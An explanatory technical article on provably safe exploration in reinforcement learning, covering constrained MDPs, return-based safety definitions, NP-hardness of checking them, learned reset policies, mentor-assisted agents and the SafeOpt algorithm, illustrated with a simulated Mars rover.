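# Provably safe exploration and neural-network agents: what the guarantees assume and what fails as the state space grows

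## Learning by trial when some errors cannot be undone

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. It tries actions, observes the results, and shifts towards actions that bring more numerical reward, without being shown which action is right. A bad trial in a board game or a simulator only wastes time, but one on a physical robot or a power grid can do irreversible damage. Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial while meeting a safety requirement throughout the learning, not only at its end.

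Some researchers prove that their methods will, with high probability, avoid every harmful trial, but they have mostly run these methods on systems with few state variables. Others train neural networks under constraints. These agents handle many more variables, but they break the constraints while they learn. Both groups start from the same mathematical model of a task.

### The model of a task, and why the agent has to explore

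A state describes the situation at one moment: for a rover, its position on a map, perhaps with its speed and battery charge. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives an action (or a probability for each action) in every state. A Markov decision process, or MDP, puts the parts of the task together:

$$\langle S, A, P, r, \gamma, \rho \rangle$$

Here $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $r(s,a)$ is the reward, and $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the history before them. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return over an episode, which is one run of $T$ steps from a starting state:

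$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\, r(s_0, a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2, a_2) + \dots + \gamma^T\, r(s_T, a_T) \,\big]$$

If the agent knew $P$ and $r$, and the task were small, it could compute the best policy without trying anything. Usually it knows neither, so it has to explore by taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict. One common method is to pick a random action some small fraction of the time. Another adds a bonus to the reward for rarely tried actions, which steers the agent toward what it knows least about. This is an efficient way to learn, but it can also lead the agent into unknown hazards.

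The classical proofs that such methods work assume ergodicity, meaning that the agent can reach every state from every other state under some policy, so no mistake is permanent. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) objects that authors present this assumption as a harmless technicality although it rarely holds in practice. A robot helicopter, for example, cannot recover from a crash. Without ergodicity, the guarantee of efficient learning no longer holds either. In the paper's simulation of Martian terrain, an agent guided only by exploration bonuses soon got stuck in a crater.

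### Three requirements that all go by the name of safety

Moldovan and Abbeel define a policy as safe if the agent, recalled at a random moment, could return to its home state with at least the probability the user sets. The definition does not cover damage along the way.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, put the requirement on the states themselves. An unknown safety function $f$ gives each state a number, and every state the agent visits must satisfy $f(s) \geq h$ for a fixed threshold $h$. (Their algorithm demands a way back as well, for reasons that their rover experiment makes plain.)

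The most common requirement comes from the constrained MDP, a framework that Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. It adds a cost $c(s,a)$, separate from the reward, and a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, c(s_t, a_t)\right] \leq d$$

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed a limit on expected cumulative cost as the standard formalism for safe exploration. They argued against the obvious alternative, a penalty inside the reward, because the designer has to guess how heavily to weigh harm against task performance. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. The proposal seems to have lasted, since *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026)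 still gives expected cumulative cost below a threshold as the usual way to express safety. It helps that a cost has the same mathematical form as a reward, so existing algorithms can work on a weighted sum of the two.

A simulated rover illustrates how much the three requirements differ. Turchetta and colleagues tested their exploration methods on a terrain model of a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars. The rover cannot climb slopes steeper than 30 degrees, and trying to may damage it. One corner of the map has a hill too steep to climb, and another has a crater that the rover can enter but not leave. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt at a too-steep climb breaches the threshold and adds an undiscounted cost of 1, and that the cost limit is 0.1 per episode.

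| What the rover does | Can it return? | Every step above the threshold? | Expected cost within 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives down into the crater and parks | No | Yes | Yes (0) |
| Tries the steep hill once in every episode, slides back, drives home | Yes | No | No (1) |
| Does the same in one episode out of twenty | Yes | No | Yes (0.05) |

In the first row, the threshold and the cost limit both allow the rover to enter a crater it cannot leave, because going downhill breaks no slope limit. A designer could penalize being in the crater, but only after working out that the crater is a trap. The experiment confirmed this problem. An explorer that respected the slope threshold but did not check for a way back quickly reached a state with no safe path onward. An explorer that checked only for a way back did no better. Its terrain model treated Mars as flat, so every place seemed to have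 a return route, and it crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted a forbidden move.

Ray and colleagues point out that requiring returnability also rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. A rover that slides down a sandy bank into a valley where it can work usefully for years violates the requirement even though it comes to no harm.

In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven formulations. One caps the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and another sets a limit that must hold at every step with probability 1. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) rates every-step limits as significantly harder to handle than cumulative ones, because the policy has to stay inside the safe region whatever the random outcomes.

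An expected-cost limit can partly enforce a stricter requirement if the designer chooses the cost well. Suppose each step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1, and let $N$ be the number of such steps in an episode. The expected cost is then $\mathbb{E}[N]$. Any episode with a violation has $N \geq 1$, so the probability of a violation is at most $\mathbb{E}[N]$. A limit of 0.01 therefore caps the chance of any violation at 1 percent per episode. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this link with a cost of $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ for unsafe states and $-\delta/(T+1)$ for safe ones. If the expected total is at most zero, the chance of ever being unsafe is at most $\delta$. With discounting, the bound can loosen by an amount of order $\delta T(1-\gamma)$.

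Keeping expected cost below a limit also keeps the probability of a violation below it, but the reverse does not hold. If each unsafe step costs 1, a policy with a one-in-a-thousand chance of entering an unsafe state and then staying there for 500 steps has an expected cost of 0.5. A limit of 0.01 rejects this policy, although its violation probability is a tenth of the 1 percent the limit was meant to allow. The 1 percent cap also applies to each episode separately, so a thousand training episodes may bring ten violations. Turchetta and colleagues give a stronger kind of guarantee, because its failure probability covers the whole run.

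A constrained MDP defines which policies are acceptable, but not how the agent can find one without first running unacceptable ones. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) state the stronger requirement that $J_c(\pi_n) \leq d$ for every episode $n$, including the first, where $\pi_n$ is the policy the agent runs in episode $n$. They note that many algorithms for constrained MDPs are safe only once they have converged. When two papers both report a "safe" learner, the first difference to check is probably whether the limit holds throughout learning or only after convergence.

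### Why nothing is safe without prior knowledge

Suppose an agent has visited some states, measured the safety function at each, and found them all safe. If the function can jump anywhere, these measurements are consistent with a new state $s$ being either safe or fatal, so the agent behaves the same way in both cases. Stepping to $s$ is fatal in one of them, but if the agent refuses every new state for this reason, it never learns anything. The same argument applies to the starting state before the first measurement.

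Several papers make versions of this point. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) makes the practical observation that an agent exploring at random can label a state undesirable only after visiting it. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) shows that even for linear systems whose behaviour depends on just two unknown numbers, no first action is safe for all their possible values. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with only two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which.

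*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) analyzes agents whose performance is certain to approach the best possible in any computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, so any event that stays within its reach eventually happens. If that event is the agent's own destruction, then with probability 1 the agent either gets destroyed or loses the ability to get itself destroyed, which the paper counts as incapacitation. The proof assumes that the true environment offers no route to near-maximal reward forever. The definition of optimality does not prevent this outcome, because it compares the agent with the best policy from its current situation, and in a trap the best policy does badly too.

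This theorem applies to agents that cannot rule out any computable world in advance. An engineer who sends a rover to Mars can rule out many of them, so the theorem is less an argument against safe exploration than against expecting it without prior assumptions about the environment.

An agent can ask someone who already knows which actions are safe instead of finding out by trial. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) let the agent query a mentor. They show that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The rate of queries can fall towards zero only under further assumptions, and in the 2025 work one of these is that knowledge carries over between similar states.

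### What the guarantees assume

Most provable methods do without a mentor and make some combination of four other purchases.

- A safe seed is a set of states, actions or policy parameters that the designer knows to be safe before learning starts. Turchetta and colleagues also require that the rover can travel between any two seed states without leaving the seed. A single state with an action that leads back to it is enough.
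- Smoothness means that similar states have similar safety values, so a measurement in one place bears on its surroundings. A seed without smoothness leaves the agent confined to the seed, and smoothness without a seed gives it no first step.
- A Lyapunov function is a function of the state that falls at every step under a given controller, rather like the height of a ball settling into a bowl. If it keeps falling, the system cannot climb out of the region where it started. Barrier functions, which are low at the start and high in unsafe regions, serve a related purpose.
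- A fallback policy is a cautious policy, assumed safe, that can take over. *DOPE* (2021) requires one whose expected cost lies strictly below the limit, and requires the algorithm to know that cost. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) likewise hands control to a safe prior policy when the agent's own plan becomes too uncertain.

Recent work still depends on assumptions about the system. Vignola and colleagues assume a prior model of the dynamics and a known bound on how far the real system departs from it. They also assume that at least one policy stays below the cost limit, with some margin, for every system within that bound.

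Smoothness needs a number before a proof can use it, and the simplest is the Lipschitz constant $L$, an upper bound on how fast a function can change per unit of distance:

$$|f(s) - f(s')| \leq L \cdot \text{distance}(s, s')$$

Suppose a rover's safety value is 30 degrees minus the slope it has to climb, and a location is safe if the value is at least zero. The rover measures a value of 20 where it stands. If it assumes the value changes by at most 4 degrees per metre, it can calculate before moving that everything within 5 metres is safe. If the value can actually change by 8 degrees per metre, only the first 2.5 metres are certain to be safe, and the rover has no warning that the ground between 2.5 and 5 metres may not be.

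A less crude method uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives a prediction and a standard deviation at every point. The standard deviation is small near a measurement and grows with distance, at a rate that depends on the kernel, a formula for how strongly the values at two points are correlated. For the Martian heights, Turchetta and colleagues used a kernel with a length scale of 14.5 metres. To decide whether a state is safe, the algorithm subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the prediction and compares the result with the threshold. If the prediction is 10 degrees, the standard deviation 3 and the multiplier 2, the result is 4 and the state passes. If the standard deviation is 6, the result is −2 and the rover has to collect more data nearby first. The multiplier can support a proof only if the true function is not too complex relative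 to the kernel. In the proofs, this condition is an upper bound on the function's RKHS norm, which measures that complexity, and someone has to supply the bound.

The rover's patch of Mars has 8,400 one-metre squares, few enough for an algorithm to store an entry for each. Doggo, a simulated four-legged robot in the benchmark of Ray and colleagues, has twelve joint controls and continuous sensor readings, so no table could list its states. Agents for such tasks use a neural-network policy, a function with many adjustable parameters that maps sensor readings to an action. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the basic training method, which estimates how the expected return would change with each parameter, then adjusts them all slightly to increase it. Because every state shares the same parameters, an adjustment that improves behaviour in one place also alters it in places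 the agent has never visited, and the basic method does not check whether the behaviour there is still safe.

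## Ergodicity and the ability to return

The classical algorithms for efficient exploration try every action often enough to learn what it does. This works only if the agent survives each trial and can return for the next one. This is easy to see in R-MAX, one of the simplest of these algorithms.

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) starts the agent with a complete but fictitious model of its environment, in which every untried action earns the highest possible reward forever. The agent computes the best plan under this model and follows it. If the plan uses only actions that the agent already knows well, it is also close to optimal in the real environment. Otherwise, the plan soon leads the agent to try an unfamiliar action, and the agent records what happens. After enough trials of an action, the agent replaces the fictitious entry for that action with the observed frequencies and plans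 again. Because there are finitely many state-action pairs to learn, the agent reaches near-optimal average reward, with high probability, in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

In the proof, "enough trials" means at least $(4NTR_{\max}/\epsilon)^3$ for each action in each state, where $N$ is the number of states, $T$ the length of the plan, $R_{\max}$ the highest reward and $\epsilon$ the tolerated error. With 100 states, plans of 10 steps, a highest reward of 1 and an error of 0.1, this comes to $6.4 \times 10^{13}$ trials. Practical versions use far fewer, but an action that wrecks the robot can be tried only once. The optimism makes this worse, because R-MAX assigns the highest reward to an unexplored cliff edge.

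Brafman and Tennenholtz do not formally assume ergodicity. They score a policy by its average reward from the worst starting state. To defend this choice, they give an example in which one action in the first state is right and another leads to a state of very low value. A learner without prior knowledge cannot tell which action is right, so it cannot be expected to do well from the first state unless it can return there. They conclude that their results are mainly of interest in ergodic environments. If an environment contains an inescapable state with zero reward, every policy scores zero from the worst start, so an agent stuck in that state still satisfies the guarantee.

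### Safety as a way home

Moldovan and Abbeel keep the exploration bonus and add a constraint. Their agent holds a belief $\beta$, a probability distribution over the transition probabilities $P$ that the real world might have. It leaves a home state $s_0$ under an outbound policy $\pi_o$. At a random time $T$ someone recalls it, and from the state $S_T$ where the recall finds it, the agent follows a return policy $\pi_r$. Let $B$ be 1 if it ever reaches home and 0 if it does not. The outbound policy is $\delta$-safe if

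$$\exists\, \pi_r \ \text{ such that } \ \mathbb{E}_\beta\, \mathbb{E}^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[\mathbb{E}^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}[B]\Big] \geq \delta$$

The innermost term is the probability, in one possible world, that the agent gets home from where it is recalled. The other two expectations average this probability over where the agent might be when recalled and over the worlds it considers possible. Since $\delta$ is a probability of success, a higher value means more caution. The agent is recalled with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, so for $\gamma = 0.999$ the recall comes after about a thousand steps on average.

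A novice helicopter pilot follows a similar rule by hovering low enough to land softly after cutting the engine at any moment. In an ergodic world the constraint has no effect, because every policy satisfies it for any $\delta$.

The definition looks more complicated than it needs to be, and Moldovan and Abbeel give three counter-examples to simpler versions.

One might label individual states or actions as safe or unsafe and keep the agent away from the unsafe ones. In their counter-example, two policies begin with the same action and pass through the same state. One of them is safe at level 0.8, while the other ends in an inescapable state with certainty. No label for the shared state is right for both, because safety also depends on how often the agent goes there. Suppose a rover has a 2 percent chance of wrecking itself each time it crosses a certain ridge. One crossing is safe at level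 0.98, but the rover survives fifty crossings with a probability of only 36 percent. (Turchetta and colleagues can work with sets of safe states, return included, because they assume known, deterministic dynamics.)

The definition requires one return policy that works across the whole belief. A way back in every possible world is not enough, because the agent may not know which world it is in. Moldovan and Abbeel describe an agent that can enter a state from which the way back is either up or left, with equal probability. If a wrong choice is final, any return policy the agent commits to succeeds half the time.

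The remaining shortcut is to average the possible worlds into one and check safety there. Suppose a pass is permanently either open or blocked, with equal probability. In the averaged world, each attempt to cross succeeds with probability one half, so an agent that keeps trying eventually gets through. In reality, if the pass is blocked, the agent never gets through. Averaging makes dangerous policies look safe because it replaces uncertainty about a permanent fact with an independent chance of success on each attempt.

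### Checking the condition is hard in general

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether $\delta$-safe policies exist is NP-hard in general. The difficulty already lies in the journey home. Their proof translates the logic problem 3SAT into a navigation problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses with three alternatives each, for example

$$(U_1 \lor U_2 \lor U_3) \land (\lnot U_1 \lor U_2 \lor \lnot U_3)$$

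The question is whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes at least one alternative true in every clause. In the navigation version, the agent walks from home to an outpost along a path that is always open, and waits there for the recall. The way back leads through one barrier per clause. Each barrier has three passages, one per alternative, and a passage is open only if its alternative is true. The agent considers every assignment equally likely.

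A return policy has to pick one passage at each barrier. Taking $U_1$ at one barrier and $\lnot U_1$ at the other never gets the agent home, while taking $U_2$ at both does in half of the possible worlds. Some return policy has a nonzero chance of getting the agent home exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast general test for safety would also solve 3SAT quickly.

A polynomial-time test would prove that P equals NP, which is still an open question. But NP-hardness does not mean that the test must take exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis says that 3SAT requires exponential time, but Fortnow and Gasarch reported in their blog *Computational Complexity* in October 2026 that OpenAI had announced a proof that the hypothesis is false. This does not help robot designers for now. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm still searches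 exhaustively on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

### A stricter condition that a computer can check

Moldovan and Abbeel get around the hardness by replacing the condition with a stricter one. Every policy that passes the new test is $\delta$-safe, although some safe policies fail it. The agent plans in the averaged world after all, but pays a penalty for each step whose outcome it is unsure of:

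$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_\beta\Big[\min\big(0,\; P(s' \mid s,a) - \bar P(s' \mid s,a)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\bar P$ is the average of $P$ under the belief. The penalty for a step is zero if the agent knows its transition probabilities exactly, and negative otherwise. They prove that the chance of getting home under $\bar P$, plus the expected sum of these penalties, is at most the true chance of getting home.

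In one of their grid worlds, each square has a height from 1 to 5, and the agent can drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time. The agent considers moving east, after which the way back crosses a square it has not yet seen. The five possible heights of that square are equally likely, and one of them would block the return, so the true chance of getting back is 0.8.

In the averaged world, each attempt at the return succeeds with probability 0.8 and the agent can keep trying, so return looks certain. The penalty corrects this. An attempt can end in two ways:

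- The agent moves on. The average probability of this is 0.8, but in a fifth of the possible worlds it is 0, which is 0.8 too low. This contributes $0.2 \times (-0.8) = -0.16$.
- The agent stays where it is. The average probability is 0.2, but in four fifths of the worlds it is 0. This contributes $0.8 \times (-0.2) = -0.16$.

Each attempt therefore carries a penalty of 0.32, and the expected number of attempts is $1/0.8 = 1.25$. The bound is $1 - 0.32 \times 1.25 = 0.6$, which gives a 0.4 chance of failure, twice the true value of 0.2.

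The factor of two comes from a worst-case step in the proof. An exact correction would multiply each deviation from the average by the chance of getting home from that state. Nobody can compute that chance for every possible world, so the proof uses only the fact that it lies between 0 and 1 and assumes the least favourable value each time. In the example, the proof therefore applies a correction of 0.16 for the success branch, as if the value of getting through varied from world to world, although it is always 1. The exact correction is 0.16 per attempt, which gives 0.8.

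The gap between the bound and the true chance of return grows with each doubtful crossing. With two independent crossings of this kind on the way home, the true chance is 0.64 and the bound is 0.2. With three, the true chance is 0.51 and the bound is −0.2, which gives no information. An agent that relies on this bound will refuse reasonably safe trips when the way home has many doubtful steps.

Once the penalty is in place, planning splits into two steps. The agent first looks for the best way home from every state. This is an ordinary MDP with the averaged transitions, a reward of 1 for reaching home and the penalty $\sigma$ everywhere else. Its solution gives a lower bound $v(s)$ on the chance of return from each state $s$. The agent then looks for the outbound policy with the highest reward plus exploration bonus, subject to

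$$\mathbb{E}^{\bar P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Big((1-\gamma)\, v(S_t) + \gamma\, \sigma(S_t, A_t)\Big)\right] \geq \delta$$

The factor $\gamma^t(1-\gamma)$ is the probability that the recall comes at step $t$, and the last term penalizes uncertainty along the agent's path before the recall. This second problem is a constrained MDP, and linear programming solves both problems efficiently. The agent takes one action, observes its surroundings, updates its belief and plans again.

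In the published pseudocode, "home" is the agent's location when it plans. So $\delta$ limits the risk of each plan, but not obviously the risk of a whole mission made of thousands of plans. An agent that accepts a 2 percent risk per plan and replans after every step could accumulate a much higher risk over the mission.

### The rover that learned more by being careful

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a simulated rover modelled on the Mars Science Laboratory. Instructions from Earth took 16.6 minutes to arrive, long enough for the rover to drive about 20 metres, so it had to plan for itself. The terrain was a real area of Mars, 2 km by 1 km, divided into 50 by 100 cells. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so many moves were irreversible. It started with a blurred height map and measured nearby heights more accurately as it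 drove.

Each run lasted 15,000 steps. The measure of success was how much the rover reduced the height model's entropy, or uncertainty about the terrain.

| Safety level $\delta$ | Fall in entropy | Planning time per step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 ± 1.47 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 ± 7.14 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 ± 3.19 |
| No safety constraint | 3,214 | 1.62 ± 0.26 |

Even the most cautious rover learned more than twice as much as the unconstrained one, which was stuck in its crater. The rover at level 0.70 learned eleven times as much. These are single figures without a measure of spread, so the exact ratios probably don't mean much, but the direction of the effect seems reliable. In randomly generated grid worlds of up to 40 by 40 squares, the safety constraint also increased the share of the map that the agent uncovered.

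Exploration at $\delta = 1$ was impossible in the Mars experiment because the belief about heights was Gaussian, which left a small chance of failure almost everywhere. A rover that checked whether it could return in the averaged world, without the penalty, did as badly as the unconstrained rover, even at level 0.98. The logical problem shown by the third counter-example therefore also arises in practice.

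The planning times are for a 5,000-cell map and 2012 software. At 5.86 seconds per step, 15,000 steps take about 24 hours of computing, compared with just under 7 hours for the unconstrained rover. The method solves a linear program over the whole map at each step, so it needs a map small enough that every cell can be listed.

### Good actions that nobody can undo

Ray and colleagues object that requiring returnability also rules out good irreversible actions, but they accept the requirement as a good rule of thumb for some robots. Their objection is stronger outside robotics, where a useful agent may have to inject drugs and send messages, neither of which can be undone.

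The best reply is probably that an agent exploring on its own often cannot tell good irreversible actions from bad ones. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, a two-action example from Plaut and colleagues, an agent forbidden to take either action loses only a chance of Heaven that it could not have taken safely.

A designer who knows that a certain one-way move is good can build this into the constraint. Moldovan and Abbeel's framework also allows a cap on the probability of leaving a predefined safe set of states and actions, so the designer can include a valley known to be a good place to work. The cost limits that Ray and colleagues prefer depend on the same kind of knowledge, since someone has to decide which states incur a cost.

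This reply is weaker when the agent has good but incomplete evidence. Suppose it believes a one-way move has a 95 percent chance of a large benefit. A return constraint rules out this move just as it would one with no benefit, because the constraint does not account for benefits. Whether that is a fault depends on how bad the other 5 percent is. Refusing seems right for a rover that nobody can repair, but returnability is the wrong requirement for an agent whose whole job consists of irreversible acts.

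### Learning the way back

Moldovan and Abbeel compute a route back from an explicit belief about every state, which is infeasible for a robot with continuous joint angles. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) instead train a neural network to find the way back. Their agent learns a forward policy, which attempts the task, and a reset policy, which tries to return the robot to its starting condition. The two policies alternate, so the robot can practise without someone resetting it after each attempt.

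Learning to reset also gives the agent a safety check. The agent trains a function $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$ that estimates how well the reset policy will do after action $a$ in state $s$. If resetting earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, this value estimates the probability of getting back. Before the forward policy takes an action, the agent checks the action's value, and if it is below a threshold $Q_{\min}$, the reset policy takes over instead. When the reset policy fails several times in a row, the agent requests a "hard reset", which a person has to carry out.

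The number of hard resets roughly measures how often the agent got stuck, and the method reduced it. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78 percent without slowing learning. In a simulated task of pushing a puck to a goal, the agent reached the same reward as standard training with half as many hard resets. A simulated running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth as many and ended with a much higher reward, because it spent less of its practice time stuck at the bottom.

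The gains depend on how well the network estimates the chance of return in states it has not visited. Eysenbach and colleagues trained a group of networks, usually 20, and in most experiments stopped the forward policy if any of them gave a low value. On the puck task, an agent with a single network failed to learn and still needed many hard resets.

Another of their grid worlds has two goals with equal reward, one of which the agent can never leave. The reset policy kept the agent out of that goal but let it reach the other, so the agent lost no reward. Eysenbach and colleagues assume that the agent can return from at least one of the states with the highest reward. The objection of Ray and colleagues matters when that assumption fails. If the only goal were the inescapable one, the reset policy would stop the agent from ever finishing its task.

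The learned check has no guarantee. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a hard reset. In the Mars simulation, the rover could detect a crater in advance because the height map already contained information about it. The network learns about its first cliff only by going over it, so a human must be able to put the robot back, and these hard resets in effect make the environment ergodic.

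### Why an agent cannot simply be careful and thorough

Cohen and colleagues prove that no agent, however carefully it explores, can both avoid destruction and eventually find the best behaviour in every computable environment.

An agent that must eventually act near-optimally in every computable world has to keep trying every course of action, including those that could destroy it, for as long as they remain available. For example, an agent may have pressed a button nine times with poor results. There is a computable world that matches everything it has seen so far, but in which the tenth press brings maximal reward forever. The agent cannot tell this world from its own, so it has to press the button again to meet the requirement. The same argument applies to every later press and to every other course of action, however complicated. If each attempt at a dangerous action carries a 1 percent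 risk of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1 percent.

An agent that simply maximizes expected reward under its beliefs can avoid this outcome, because at some point it may judge that further exploration is not worth the risk and stop. It may then never discover the best behaviour. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, and suggest the more modest aim of doing at least as well as a mentor.

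The agent Mentee leaves all its exploration to a mentor. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. Because it starts with a finite amount to learn, the probability of handing over falls to zero over time, and in the limit its performance matches or exceeds the mentor's. In a test on a 10-by-10 grid world, each square held a permanent trap with probability 0.2. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control on 6.7 percent of steps and did better than both its mentor and three agents that explored for themselves until they fell into traps.

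Mentee explores as safely as its mentor does, but this guarantee doesn't cover its other actions. It can still enter a trap while exploiting beliefs that are wrong.

### Asking only when the situation is unfamiliar

Plaut and colleagues close part of this gap. The guarantee for their 2025 algorithm also covers the steps on which the agent acts alone, and it includes a rate. The agent gets no resets, some of its mistakes may be permanent, and it may never see the same state twice. They measure regret as the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state. An agent that falls into a trap the mentor would have avoided therefore accumulates regret forever, even if it does its best inside the trap.

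The central assumption concerns what a piece of advice is worth nearby. Let $\pi^m(s)$ be the mentor's action in state $s$, and $\mu(s,a)$ the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ avoids catastrophe. Then for some constant $L$,

$$|\mu(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu(s, \pi^m(s'))| \leq L\,\|s - s'\|$$

If the mentor recommended an action in a similar state $s'$, using it in $s$ is almost as safe as asking again. Whether this assumption holds depends on how one describes the state. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped at a diameter of 3 mm, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would not be similar in the relevant sense, and a description that recorded only the diameter would violate the assumption.

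At each step the algorithm does the following:

1. A standard learning algorithm, trained on the mentor's past answers, proposes an action.
2. The agent looks through its record of unfamiliar states in which it asked for help, and finds the nearest one where the mentor chose that same action.
3. If this state is further away than a threshold $\varepsilon$, the agent asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

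The agent also occasionally asks at random, to keep the learning algorithm trained. The agent needs to know the distances between states but not $L$, which is unusual among methods that rely on smoothness.

Asking for help in unfamiliar states limits the harm of each mistake. When the agent acts alone and disagrees with the mentor, the mentor has recommended the same action within a distance of $\varepsilon$, so the mistake adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk. Suppose the agent runs for $T$ steps in a state space with $n$ dimensions. If it sets $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$, the number of mistakes grows roughly as $T^{1/(2n+2)}$, but the harm per mistake shrinks faster. The expected total of added risk therefore falls as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. The agent becomes safer relative to its mentor the longer the run it plans for, and both its regret and its number of questions grow roughly as

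$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

This grows more slowly than $T$, so the agent asks less often on average as $T$ grows, but the rate of decline depends heavily on the dimension $n$. Over a million steps, ignoring constant factors, the agent asks on about 3 percent of steps with one dimension, 10 percent with two and 53 percent with ten. With ten dimensions, it would need $10^{22}$ steps to get down to 10 percent. The decline is slower in higher dimensions because the agent needs advice throughout the state space, and the number of small regions to cover grows exponentially with the dimension. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a set of earlier examples could considerably reduce the amount of advice needed.

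The paper also states that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It requires the agent to measure exactly how similar two states are, and recognizing unfamiliar inputs reliably is an unsolved problem for neural networks. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is not too complicated. The agent also inherits the mentor's errors, because the guarantee only compares the agent with the mentor.

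The agent also needs a mentor who is available at any moment, and a rover with a 16.6-minute communication delay to Earth does not have one. In their earlier paper, Plaut and colleagues mention two results that need no outside help. Both instead assume that the agent starts with a policy that satisfies the safety limits by a margin, observes the safety costs, and is periodically reset.

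## Growing a safe set from a known safe start

A rover on Mars has no mentor within reach, but if safety values change only gradually across the terrain, it can judge whether nearby ground is safe before driving there. It can then take a measurement at the new position and use it to judge the ground around that position.

Several algorithms start from a safe seed and maintain a certified safe set, which contains every state or setting inferred to be safe so far. They act only inside this set, and their measurements there can expand it.

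### SafeOpt: choices without lasting effects

In the simplest case, one choice does not affect which choices are available next. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) designed the SafeOpt algorithm for this case in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. For example, a therapist picks a pattern of electrical stimulation for a patient with a spinal cord injury, observes the response, and picks another pattern. A bad pattern may hurt the patient, but the therapist can still try any other pattern next. Sui and colleagues note that Moldovan and Abbeel solve a more general problem, but with more complicated algorithms and no guarantee that exploration converges.

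Some robotics problems also fit this description. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used SafeOpt to tune the controller of a flying robot. Each choice is a set of controller parameters, and each trial is a flight with them. The algorithm doesn't require a model of how the robot moves, only a measurement of how well each flight went. But this works only if the robot starts each flight in the same condition.

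SafeOpt looks for the setting $x$ with the highest value $f(x)$, and has to avoid every setting with $f(x)$ below the threshold $h$. Each trial gives it a noisy measurement of $f(x)$. A Gaussian process turns the measurements so far into an interval for every setting:

$$\mu_{t-1}(x) \pm \sqrt{\beta_t}\;\sigma_{t-1}(x)$$

Here $\mu_{t-1}$ and $\sigma_{t-1}$ are the prediction and standard deviation after $t-1$ measurements, and $\beta_t$ is the confidence multiplier. The algorithm keeps only the part of the interval that agrees with all earlier ones, so the intervals never widen. Call the lower end $l_t(x)$ and the upper end $u_t(x)$. A new setting $x'$ joins the certified set if some setting $x$ already in the set satisfies

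$$l_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \geq h$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two settings and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant. The left-hand side is a worst case. It supposes that the true value at $x$ is as low as the interval allows, and that the function then falls as fast as it can all the way to $x'$. If the result is still above the threshold, $x'$ is safe.

SafeOpt then has to decide which certified setting to try. It considers two kinds:

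- A potential maximizer is a setting that could still be the best in the set, because its upper end is at least as high as every lower end.
- An expander is a setting that could enlarge the set. If its true value were as high as $u_t(x)$, at least one new setting would pass the test above.

Among all of these, the algorithm tries the one with the widest interval.

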